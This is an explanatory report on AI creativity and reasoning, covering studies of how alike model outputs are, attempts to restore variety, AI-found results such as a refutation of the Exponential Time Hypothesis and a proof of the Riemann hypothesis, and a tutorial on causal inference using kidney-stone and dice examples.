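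All nine combinations of model and task had values below 1. The most striking was 0.18, for GPT-5.4's slogans. Of the 659 slogans people wrote, 650 differed from all the others.

For alternate uses, the ratio depends heavily on what counts as similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.31 when a program compared the meaning of whole answers, but 0.72 when Azad and Baten counted answers as similar only if they proposed the same use. GPT-5.4 scored 0.87 on that stricter count and Gemini 0.94. Some of what looks like repeated ideas may therefore be repeated phrasing. But models can repeat ideas a good deal even when the ratio is near 1. For example, if two people proposed the same use 5% of the time and two model answers did so 18% of the time, the ratio would be 0.86.

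Azad and Baten also estimate how likely someone using a model is to clash with other users, treating the extra similarity, Δ, as the chance of a clash with any one of them. With X other users, the chance of at least one clash is 1 − e^(−XΔ). For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ is 0.33, which gives 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. Treating similarity as a probability is questionable, so the exact figures are too, but the risk does rise with the number of users. A slogan writer therefore loses little by using a model if no competitors use it, but a lot if they all do.

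Using several different models might help, but their answers are becoming more alike. Patel and colleagues gave the Alternate Uses Task and 100 open-ended requests from real users to 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared the answers of models that different providers released at around the same time. The average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the real requests. The trend was downward in all 1,000 reruns of the analysis with different selections of models.

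Patel and colleagues conclude that models are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks, which goes further than their data. They measured how similar the answers were, not how good or original. They also compared each model's whole list of uses as a single text, without controlling for length. Longer lists would tend to overlap more, so the larger fall could partly reflect newer models writing more.

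### When people write with AI

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) studied what happens to a group's ideas when its members use AI. In March 2026 they recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote four metaphors, for experiences such as the most boring class they had ever sat through. One group worked alone. A second group first saw five suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A third group came up with their own metaphors and used GPT-4o only to help explain them.

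Dong and Yakura measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to the average of all the others on the same topic, so a higher number means a less varied group:

| How people wrote | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| With AI suggestions | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Own metaphor, AI help with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI suggestions made the metaphors of both native and non-native speakers more alike. AI help with the explanations made the explanations more alike but made little difference to the metaphors. Non-native speakers were more varied than native speakers when they wrote alone, but this difference was no longer detectable among writers who saw suggestions. Dong and Yakura say that AI suggestions erased the non-native speakers' advantage, but this is uncertain because their direct test of whether the gap had changed was not significant.

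Although the suggestions led to fewer different ideas across the group, they helped individual writers. A separate group of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing how they were written. The suggestions made both native and non-native speakers' metaphors more fitting and better explained, and made native speakers' metaphors more novel and surprising. Novelty increased most among the weakest metaphors. Dong and Yakura conclude that the best ones gained little or nothing. This holds for non-native speakers, but native speakers' best metaphors still gained about 4.5 points out of 100.

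They also tried replacing the writers with models. For every participant, they wrote a description covering traits such as age, education, first language and politics, and had a model (GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3.5-27b) answer as that person. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had used AI suggestions. The best simulation, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75% of the variety of people writing alone. This simulation improved when the simulated non-native speakers wrote in their own languages and then translated, but its similarity score was still 0.528.

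Raising the temperature made the models' answers more varied, but the gains levelled off at a similarity of about 0.50, which was still less varied than any human group. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 got past that level, and about one in seven of its words was then gibberish. Dong and Yakura call this a structural constraint on current models. Their evidence does show that giving a model a thousand biographies doesn't produce the variety found by asking a thousand people. However, it covers only one very short task and one kind of description, and a list of demographic facts leaves out most of what makes two people think differently.

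### Attempts to restore variety

Personality descriptions did more to increase variety in Azad and Baten's tests. They gave the models 32 personalities, one for every combination of high and low on five standard traits. Variety increased in every combination of model and task except one of the nine, GPT-5.4 on alternate uses. The variety of GPT-5.4's slogans rose from 0.18 to about 0.93, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0.67 to 0.96, which was not reliably different from people's. A better prompt can therefore remove much of a model's repetition on slogans. Azad and Baten didn't test whether the more varied slogans were also good.

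Another option is to change the model itself, and *CreativityNeuro*, by Schapiro, Park and colleagues, describes a way to do this without retraining. They run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". To estimate roughly how much each of the model's weights matters for a prompt, they multiply the weight's size by the strength of the signals passing through it. They then slightly enlarge the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones.

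They tried this on six small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the Divergent Association Task, the adjusted models reached the 94th percentile of people on average, compared with the 88th for the best prompting. Then 720 people rated answers to the Alternate Uses Task and to a task of designing a game show challenge. On alternate uses, originality rose by a modest but noticeable 0.36 of a standard deviation and surprise by 0.43. Measures of repetition fell on all three tasks.

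Raters found ideas from models adjusted with CreativityNeuro more original but less useful. One adjusted model generated the idea of hollowing out a book, gluing in strips of wood and tuning it as a marimba, which raters found original and surprising but not very useful. An unadjusted model had produced the idea of using a book as a planter. People still have to choose which odd ideas are worth keeping. CreativityNeuro also requires access to a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their leading models.

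Dong and Yakura's results suggest that groups can keep their ideas varied without any change to the model if people think of ideas themselves before using AI. The variety then comes from the people rather than the AI.

### Larger models and variety

In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (June 2026), Tan, Choy and colleagues found that larger models were no less repetitive than smaller ones. They gave models 300 problems of each of three kinds: practical puzzles that require an unusual use of everyday objects, research ideas, and stories with a fixed beginning and end.

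They measured variety with semantic entropy. At each step of a solution the model writes ten possible continuations, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. If group C has probability P(C), the entropy is −Σ P(C) log P(C). With natural logarithms, ten equally likely continuations that all mean different things give 2.30, two equal groups give 0.69, and ten versions of one idea give 0. On 50 of the puzzles, this measure agreed with people's judgments of which model had the broader ideas better than four simpler measures did. A panel of AI judges separately scored whether the finished solutions worked. Some of the results for the practical puzzles were:

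| Model | Variety (semantic entropy) | Solution quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2.19 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna 33B | 2.17 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.08 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 2.08 | 0.63 |

The largest Llama model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. Its solutions scored almost twice as high, but its ideas were no more varied. Tan and colleagues conclude that convergent performance improves with size but divergent exploration does not.

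However, if the logarithms are natural, as is usual, every model in the table is close to the maximum score of 2.30. A score of 2.08 corresponds to eight equally likely ideas out of ten, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better. On the stories, where the small Llama model scored only 1.89, GPT-4o reached 2.17. The models are also old by current standards, and the newest is from the 2025 Qwen3 family. The result is therefore good evidence that size does not reliably add variety, but weak evidence that it never can.

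Zhuo and colleagues seem to contradict it. In October 2026 they published Divergent Association scores for 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. They collected 700 answers from each model. Scores rose by an average of about 1.5 points for each tenfold increase in size, but the gains shrank as models grew. A second experiment, in which the models wrote plot summaries for 250 real films, showed the same pattern.

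The two findings are compatible because Zhuo and colleagues measured how far apart the words are within one answer, while Tan and colleagues measured how much a model's possible answers differ from one another. A larger model can improve on the first measure without improving on the second. This also fits the data from Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, in which models with higher general ability tended to give less varied answers on both benchmarks of variety (correlations of −0.59 and −0.32).

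Size also matters less than who trained the model. In Zhuo and colleagues' results, models from the French company Mistral scored about 12 points higher than models of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen family. At 1.5 points for each tenfold increase in size, a model would have to be about a hundred million times larger to gain 12 points from size alone. The 1.5 figure is uncertain because the sizes of the closed models are outside estimates, but the comparison between Mistral and Qwen uses sizes that both companies publish.

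## Original results in mathematics and science

Producing a new result in mathematics or science is a harder test of originality than a word test. A language model can score well on a word test by memorising a list of words with unrelated meanings, but it can't memorise the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In mathematics, people also agree on what counts as success, because a proof is either correct or incorrect.

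Even so, the training data may contain part of an answer. In September 2026 OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread begun in 2024, reports that Buckmaster worried OpenAI might have trained on their Codex sessions. A model trained on such drafts would start well ahead of one trained only on published work.

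### Proposing, checking and revising

AI systems usually find new results by repeating a cycle in which a model proposes a candidate, something checks it, and the model uses the outcome to propose a better one. An early success was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

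FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings, with every digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings form a line. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. For n = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 make a cap set, and no larger one exists. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set for n = 8 contained 496 strings.

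The researchers wrote a short program that builds a cap set by adding strings one at a time, skipping any that would complete a line. They left out the rule for deciding which strings to try first, and the language model filled it in. A computer then ran the program and scored it by the size of the resulting cap set. FunSearch prompted the model with some of the better programs to get an improved version, and after a huge number of rounds it found a cap set of 512 strings. Most proposals were useless, but that hardly mattered because the scoring step filtered them out. FunSearch also kept its programs in separate groups so that one early success would not make all later proposals alike.

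In 2025, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced AlphaEvolve, which could revise whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best method since 1969 had needed 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result for about 75% and beat it for about 20%.

Both systems needed people to write a scoring program for each problem. Scoring programs suit questions about size or speed, where one candidate can be slightly better than another, but they help little with proofs, because a nearly correct proof gets no partial score. Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, provides one checker for almost all of mathematics. Reasoning models and agents can also run their own tests as they work.

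Anthropic describes one such search, from when the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, which all failed, and Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of short programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. Claude found a new lower bound that fell well short of the hypothesis, but Sumner had left every mathematical choice to the model.

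### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clearest case of a major result found without human guidance is from October 2026 and concerns 3-SAT. In this logic problem, a formula sets a list of conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to determine whether any choice of true and false values meets all of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, which for 100 variables is about 10³⁰, too many to try.

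Cleverer methods avoid trying every choice, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that even these must take exponential time. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers studied the hypothesis because, if true, it meant many other problems were hard as well.

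Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved it false. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), apart from a much smaller factor. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which approaches zero as n grows and so eventually drops below any constant c. It shrinks very slowly, though. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, and about 0.02 when n is 2 to the power of about a million.

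Nobody will use this algorithm to solve real problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with this running time tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. But the algorithm shows that a limit researchers had relied on for 27 years doesn't exist. Finding it required looking where people commonly assumed there was nothing to find, much as solving the nine-dot puzzle requires drawing outside the square.

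According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company's model found the paper's core algorithm on October 16, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The question the model was working on, however, came from the researchers Impagliazzo and Paturi.

Along with the usual work on satisfiability, the paper cites several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and on tensor rank, a notion from the study of fast matrix multiplication. References can't show how a proof works, but these suggest that the model drew on algebra from well outside logic. It wasn't the first to do so, since one of the references, from 2024, had already connected tensor rank with another hard search problem.

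Two companies' models found similar results at nearly the same time. This might suggest that the idea was easy to find, but Lobachevsky and Bolyai also discovered non-Euclidean geometry separately, and they are no less respected for it. Within days of the result coming out, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A person guided much more of the work in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to Scientific American, the problem had such a reputation that most serious mathematicians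 would not try it.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that the number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most about x^(7/8). There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ primes below 10¹⁶, so the estimate could be off by up to about 10¹⁴, or roughly a third. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce the maximum error to about 10⁸, or less than one part in a million.

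Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis by November 16. They started from another argument in OpenAI's release, according to the timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035.

The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials and have their own Riemann hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, you construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. If the zero at each solution repeats five times, there are at most 20 solutions. The method is powerful because it makes this number of repeats, called the multiplicity, high.

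Stepanov's method was difficult to use on the original hypothesis because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof avoids this problem by using theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift imitates one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested chaining √X lifts together, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

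Alpöge contributed a great deal. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler "toy" setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The work was a collaboration, but it is poor evidence that people supply the ideas and AI the labour, because the step that most surprised the human expert came from Claude.

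Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors. The proof is correct, but people don't yet understand it well. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

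The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, written as Persiflage (2026). He thinks Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Calegari thinks the work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin, because people have a proof to study.

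### Whether AI merely searches

Calegari also borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. He wrote that Alpöge "found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf". Calegari later agreed with a reader that this unfairly suggested a lack of agency, and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement.

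Every human proof is in the library of possible texts, but nobody could find one by blind search. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ texts of just 1,000 characters. The common reply to AI discoveries, that the machine is only searching, therefore leaves out how it chooses where to search. Anthropic's model found its 3-SAT algorithm in 14 million tokens, so it must have been very good at judging where to look, which is a large part of what we call having good ideas in people.

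A narrower version of the reply, that AI tries examples until one refutes a conjecture, is easier to test. For example, a single even number that lacks some property refutes the conjecture that all even numbers have it, and a computer can try billions. But trying even numbers one by one can't prove that they all have the property. If AI relied on trying examples, most of its results should be counterexamples.

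*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI resolved some of these alone, and people who relied heavily on AI resolved the others. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar proportion in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of 372 results were counterexamples.

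Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, doubts that the distinction between finding counterexamples and proving general statements means much. To solve the unit distance problem, AI had to find infinitely many counterexamples, which is close to proving a general statement. If he is right, the count is weaker evidence, and the complaint that AI only finds counterexamples is weaker too. In May 2026, Gasarch had suggested that such successes might stay rare, but by September he wrote that this "did not age well".

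The October results also don't look like brute force in the resources they used. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each took three hours of computing and cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI said that almost every result came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The company published the prompts for only ten results, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the prompts helped.

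OpenAI's model also failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it had to work on, solving fewer than 10% (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). This is a real limit, but it doesn't show that people do better, because they had solved none of those problems when the model started.

### How original the ideas are

Most of these results are combinational or exploratory by Boden's definitions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a method used for one kind of number system and applied it to another. Leech and colleagues see almost no originality in OpenAI's earlier 7/8 result, because its paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But they also quote Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the whole hypothesis. If experts knew both methods but never saw what they could do together, then combining them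 was original.

Roman Sauer describes a similar case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses to the October release. Sauer's favourite trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different theory. OpenAI's model used the trick and two papers based on it to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeats a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and reuses them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also writes of "clever new ideas" throughout the 372 papers.

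One result came from abandoning the standard approach. In 1970 mathematicians proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open. Mathematicians usually tried to extend the 1970 result to fractions by looking for a certain type of formula that picks out the whole numbers among them, but nobody could find one. The 62-page proof in OpenAI's release does not use such a formula. It relies on two other new results from the same release.

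None of this is clearly transformational in Boden's sense. The models answered questions that people had asked, using definitions that people had made. Gasarch suspects that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics, so by his estimate nearly everything mathematicians do isn't transformational either. But the remaining 1% may matter most. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says that his second-best theorem takes only a few pages to prove once the right preliminary concepts are in place. A count of solved problems leaves out such concepts, so it doesn't measure how well AI can invent them.

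Nicholas Williams points out in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. It is easy to negate an axiom, as in non-Euclidean geometry, or to produce a new conjecture. Deciding which of these deserve years of work is much harder, and Lean can't check that decision.

Lance Fortnow expects a limit in problem-solving as well. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that he believes settling it will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He admits that his earlier expectations of AI were too low. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but in less than five years it was finding proofs itself.

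Mathematicians who object to the AI companies' conduct mostly accept what the models can do. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticise the companies' aims. They still state that models can solve major open problems in many fields, a claim they had every reason to dispute if they could.

### Work without an automatic checker

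Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The way developers train models would help explain this gap. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. A proof checker provides one reliably and with little computation, but nobody has a program that can determine whether a research question is worth asking.

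OpenAI's model produced proofs that pass Lean, but its explanations of them are much less dependable. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say in *oai-math-revised* that the write-ups can be hard to understand and can leave out citations. They have set up a project for mathematicians to rewrite them. Henry Wilton, who works on several of the solved problems, judged at a glance that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". Missing citations make originality harder to judge, because readers can't easily see which ideas came from earlier work.

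The best-known trials of research ideas are from 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover newer models. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language technology to write proposals, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce others on the same topics. Then 79 experts, 24 of whom had also written proposals, rated the ideas without knowing which ones the AI had written. The AI's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

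Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers rated the papers, the AI's ideas dropped much more from their original scores than the human ideas did, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures. The AI had been better at sounding original than at proposing something that worked, and reviewers could not have known this from the proposals. A single older model produced all the AI ideas, so the trial is weak evidence about the models that were proving famous conjectures in late 2026.

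AI did better in a biology trial, though the task was easier in one respect. Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer*, tested Google's AI co-scientist, a team of agents built on Gemini 2.0. They asked it how certain pieces of DNA come to be in many different species of bacteria, a question José Penadés's laboratory had answered but not yet published on. The system's top hypothesis matched the laboratory's answer, which was that these pieces of DNA build their own shells and attach them to the tails of various viruses, and the tails get the DNA into different bacteria. However, the group had published a paper in 2023 on how the same DNA takes viral tails, so the remaining step was smaller than it first seemed.

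The gap between AI systems' results on checkable and open-ended work may exist partly because open-ended work takes so long to evaluate. A computer can check a long proof in days or less, but testing 43 research ideas took experts more than 4,000 hours, and the model being tested is out of date by the time such a trial ends. Developers face the same delay in training, because a model can't practise a task millions of times when a laboratory needs months to judge each attempt.

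## What causal reasoning is and how causal inference works

Much of what a laboratory does in those months is causal reasoning, the second ability in which many people think humans are ahead of AI. People also do it every day, as when they blame a headache on last night's wine. Causal inference is the set of methods researchers have developed for getting such judgments right. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three frameworks in the field, defines it as "the science of understanding the consequences of interventions" and notes that it needs stronger assumptions than the study of associations does. These methods are also needed to mark a causal reasoning test fairly, because a popular answer can be wrong.

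### The ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, ranks questions on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a typical question for each:

| Rung | Activity | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
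| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

Association describes how strongly one fact is evidence for another, written P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X. Intervention describes what would happen to Y if someone set X to the value x from outside, written P(Y | do(X = x)). Counterfactuals describe how a particular case, whose outcome we already know, would have turned out if something had been different.

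Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse one rung with another. Assaad's lecture slides, *Causal Inference* (2026), include two questions about exercise. The first, whether people who exercise more tend to have less heart disease, is only about association, and the answer could be yes just because healthy people find it easier to exercise. The second, whether exercising reduces cholesterol, is about intervention.

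Bareinboim and colleagues use a dice game to show how much seeing and doing can differ. Someone rolls two dice out of sight and reports only their total and their difference. If the total is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. Suppose instead that the person decides to report a total of 2 whatever the dice show. The difference will then be 0 only when the dice match, which happens one time in six. So P(difference = 0 | total = 2) is 1, but P(difference = 0 | do(total = 2)) is 1/6, because the total is evidence about the difference but has no effect on it.

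### Models and graphs

To calculate such answers, Pearl uses a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable gets its value from its direct causes and from chance. A model of surgery for kidney stones might have three:

size = f(U₁)

treatment = g(size, U₂)

result = h(size, treatment, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, such as the patient's diet or which surgeon was on duty, and a full model also gives their probabilities. The equations work in one direction only, so changing the treatment can change the result, but not the reverse.

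The operation do(treatment = A) replaces the equation for treatment with "treatment = A" and leaves the other equations unchanged. This assumes that setting the treatment in the real world wouldn't change the other equations, which can be wrong. If a hospital started using the same surgery for every patient, its surgeons might get better at it, which would change h.

A causal graph drops the formulas and keeps only arrows from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Here the arrows are size → treatment, size → result and treatment → result. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a graph's knowledge is in its missing arrows. Including an arrow only allows for a direct effect, which might be tiny, while omitting one rules it out.

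Stone size is a confounder in this graph, a common cause of two other variables. If large stones make doctors more likely to choose one operation and also make success less likely, treatment and result will correlate even if both operations are equally good.

A collider is a variable with two causes. The total of two dice is a collider, because each die affects it. The dice are independent, but anyone who learns that the total is 7 and the first die shows 3 knows that the second shows 4. Colliders can mislead researchers who don't notice them. Suppose a hospital admits only people who have at least one of two unrelated diseases. Any patient without one disease must have the other, so in the hospital's records each disease will seem to protect against the other.

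### Adjusting for a confounder

The standard example of a confounder comes from real operations. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared treatments for kidney stones and counted one as successful if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 mm, after three months. Treatment A is open surgery and treatment B is a form of keyhole surgery:

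| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B did better overall, but A did better for both small and large stones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. According to *Confounding*, a post on machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou's website, doctors tried to avoid open surgery except for very large stones. Three-quarters of A's patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of B's, so A got most of the difficult cases.

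The back-door formula corrects for this:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

Here X is the treatment, Y is success and z is the size of the stone. The formula comes from two facts about the graph. First, the choice of treatment doesn't affect how big the stone was before treatment, so each size should be weighted by its share of all patients, whichever treatment they had. Second, among patients with stones of the same size, treatment and success are linked only by the treatment's effect, so the observed success rate is the same as the rate we would get by intervening.

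Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%). Gutmann (2025), in *Actions and their Effects*, does the calculation:

A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

So A succeeds about 83% of the time and B about 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures. If surgeons had used A on all 700 patients, they could have expected about 583 successes, compared with about 545 for B.

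The formula gets its name from back-door paths, which are paths between X and Y that start with an arrow pointing into X, such as treatment ← size → result. The formula works for any set of variables z that blocks every such path and contains nothing that X affects. Adjusting for a confounder blocks a path, but adjusting for a collider can open one, so adjusting for every variable in the data may give a worse answer than adjusting for none.

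The same numbers could come from a table whose columns showed low and high blood pressure after the operation, instead of small and large stones. If nothing affected both the choice of treatment and the result, part of B's benefit would come from keeping blood pressure low, and adjusting for blood pressure would wrongly remove that part. The raw comparison would correctly favor B. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, no statistical test on the table could show which treatment to choose. A doctor also has to know whether the variable in the columns came before the treatment or resulted from it.

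The case for A is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. With this many patients, the standard error of the adjusted 5-point difference is about 3.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance, as could B's lead in the raw figures. There may also be other confounders. The post on Bottou's website suggests the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could have affected both the choice of operation and its outcome. If so, adjusting for it could reverse the conclusion again.

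### Randomised trials

A randomised trial deals with confounders that nobody has measured or thought of. Researchers assign each patient's treatment by something like a coin toss, which replaces the equation treatment = g(size, U₂) with treatment = coin. In the graph, this removes every arrow into treatment and therefore every back-door path. The success rate among patients who got A then estimates P(success | do(A)), with no formula needed. One group may still get more of the difficult cases by chance, but large imbalances become less likely as the trial grows.

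Sometimes adjustment can't replace a trial even when the confounder is known. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic whose doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. In one version of the example, treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40% of all patients, and treatment 1 only the youngest 30%. But in the clinic's records, treatment 1 cures 30 of every 80 people who get it, or 37.5%, and treatment 0 cures nobody, because everyone who gets it is too old to benefit. A randomised trial would show the true rates of 40% and 30%, but adjusting for age wouldn't, because no two patients of the same age got different treatments.

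Researchers can't randomise everything. They can't ethically make people smoke for thirty years, and doctors may refuse to let random assignment overrule their judgment about a patient. Trials also leave individual cases unexplained, because each patient gets one treatment and nobody sees how the same person would have done on the other.

### Working out a counterfactual

Pearl's method for questions about individual cases has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Suppose exam scores follow the equation score = 50 + 10 × hours + U, where hours is the time a student spent studying. U is everything else that affected the score, and it averages zero across students. One student studied for 1 hour and scored 65. To find out what she would have scored after 3 hours:

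1. Abduction uses what happened to work out U. Since 65 = 50 + 10 + U, U is 5.
2. Action changes the equation for hours to hours = 3.
3. Prediction puts these together: 50 + 30 + 5 = 85.

For a randomly chosen student, do(hours = 3) gives an expected score of 80, because the average U is zero. This student would have scored 85, because her real score was 5 points higher than her studying alone would predict. We are assuming she would still have had those 5 points if she had studied longer. That is reasonable if they came from talent, but not if they came from a good night's sleep that two more hours of studying would have cut short.

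Usually the facts don't determine U exactly, so abduction gives only probabilities. In 2021, Bareinboim and colleagues worked through an example with an invented disease that a quarter of people naturally resist. Resistant patients always survive if they take a drug, and 70% survive without it. Other patients always die if they take the drug, and 30% survive without it. Doctors can't see who is resistant, but they usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

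The drug's apparent effect differs on each rung. In the records, 74% of patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug would have saved only about 2% of the patients who went without it and died, and it would have killed about 89% of those who went without it and survived. So the doctors were mostly prescribing it to the right people, and a health official who gave it to everyone because of the 74% figure would cause many deaths.

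### Learning the graph from data

All of these calculations start from a given graph. Causal discovery means working out the graph from data, mainly by checking which variables are independent of each other.

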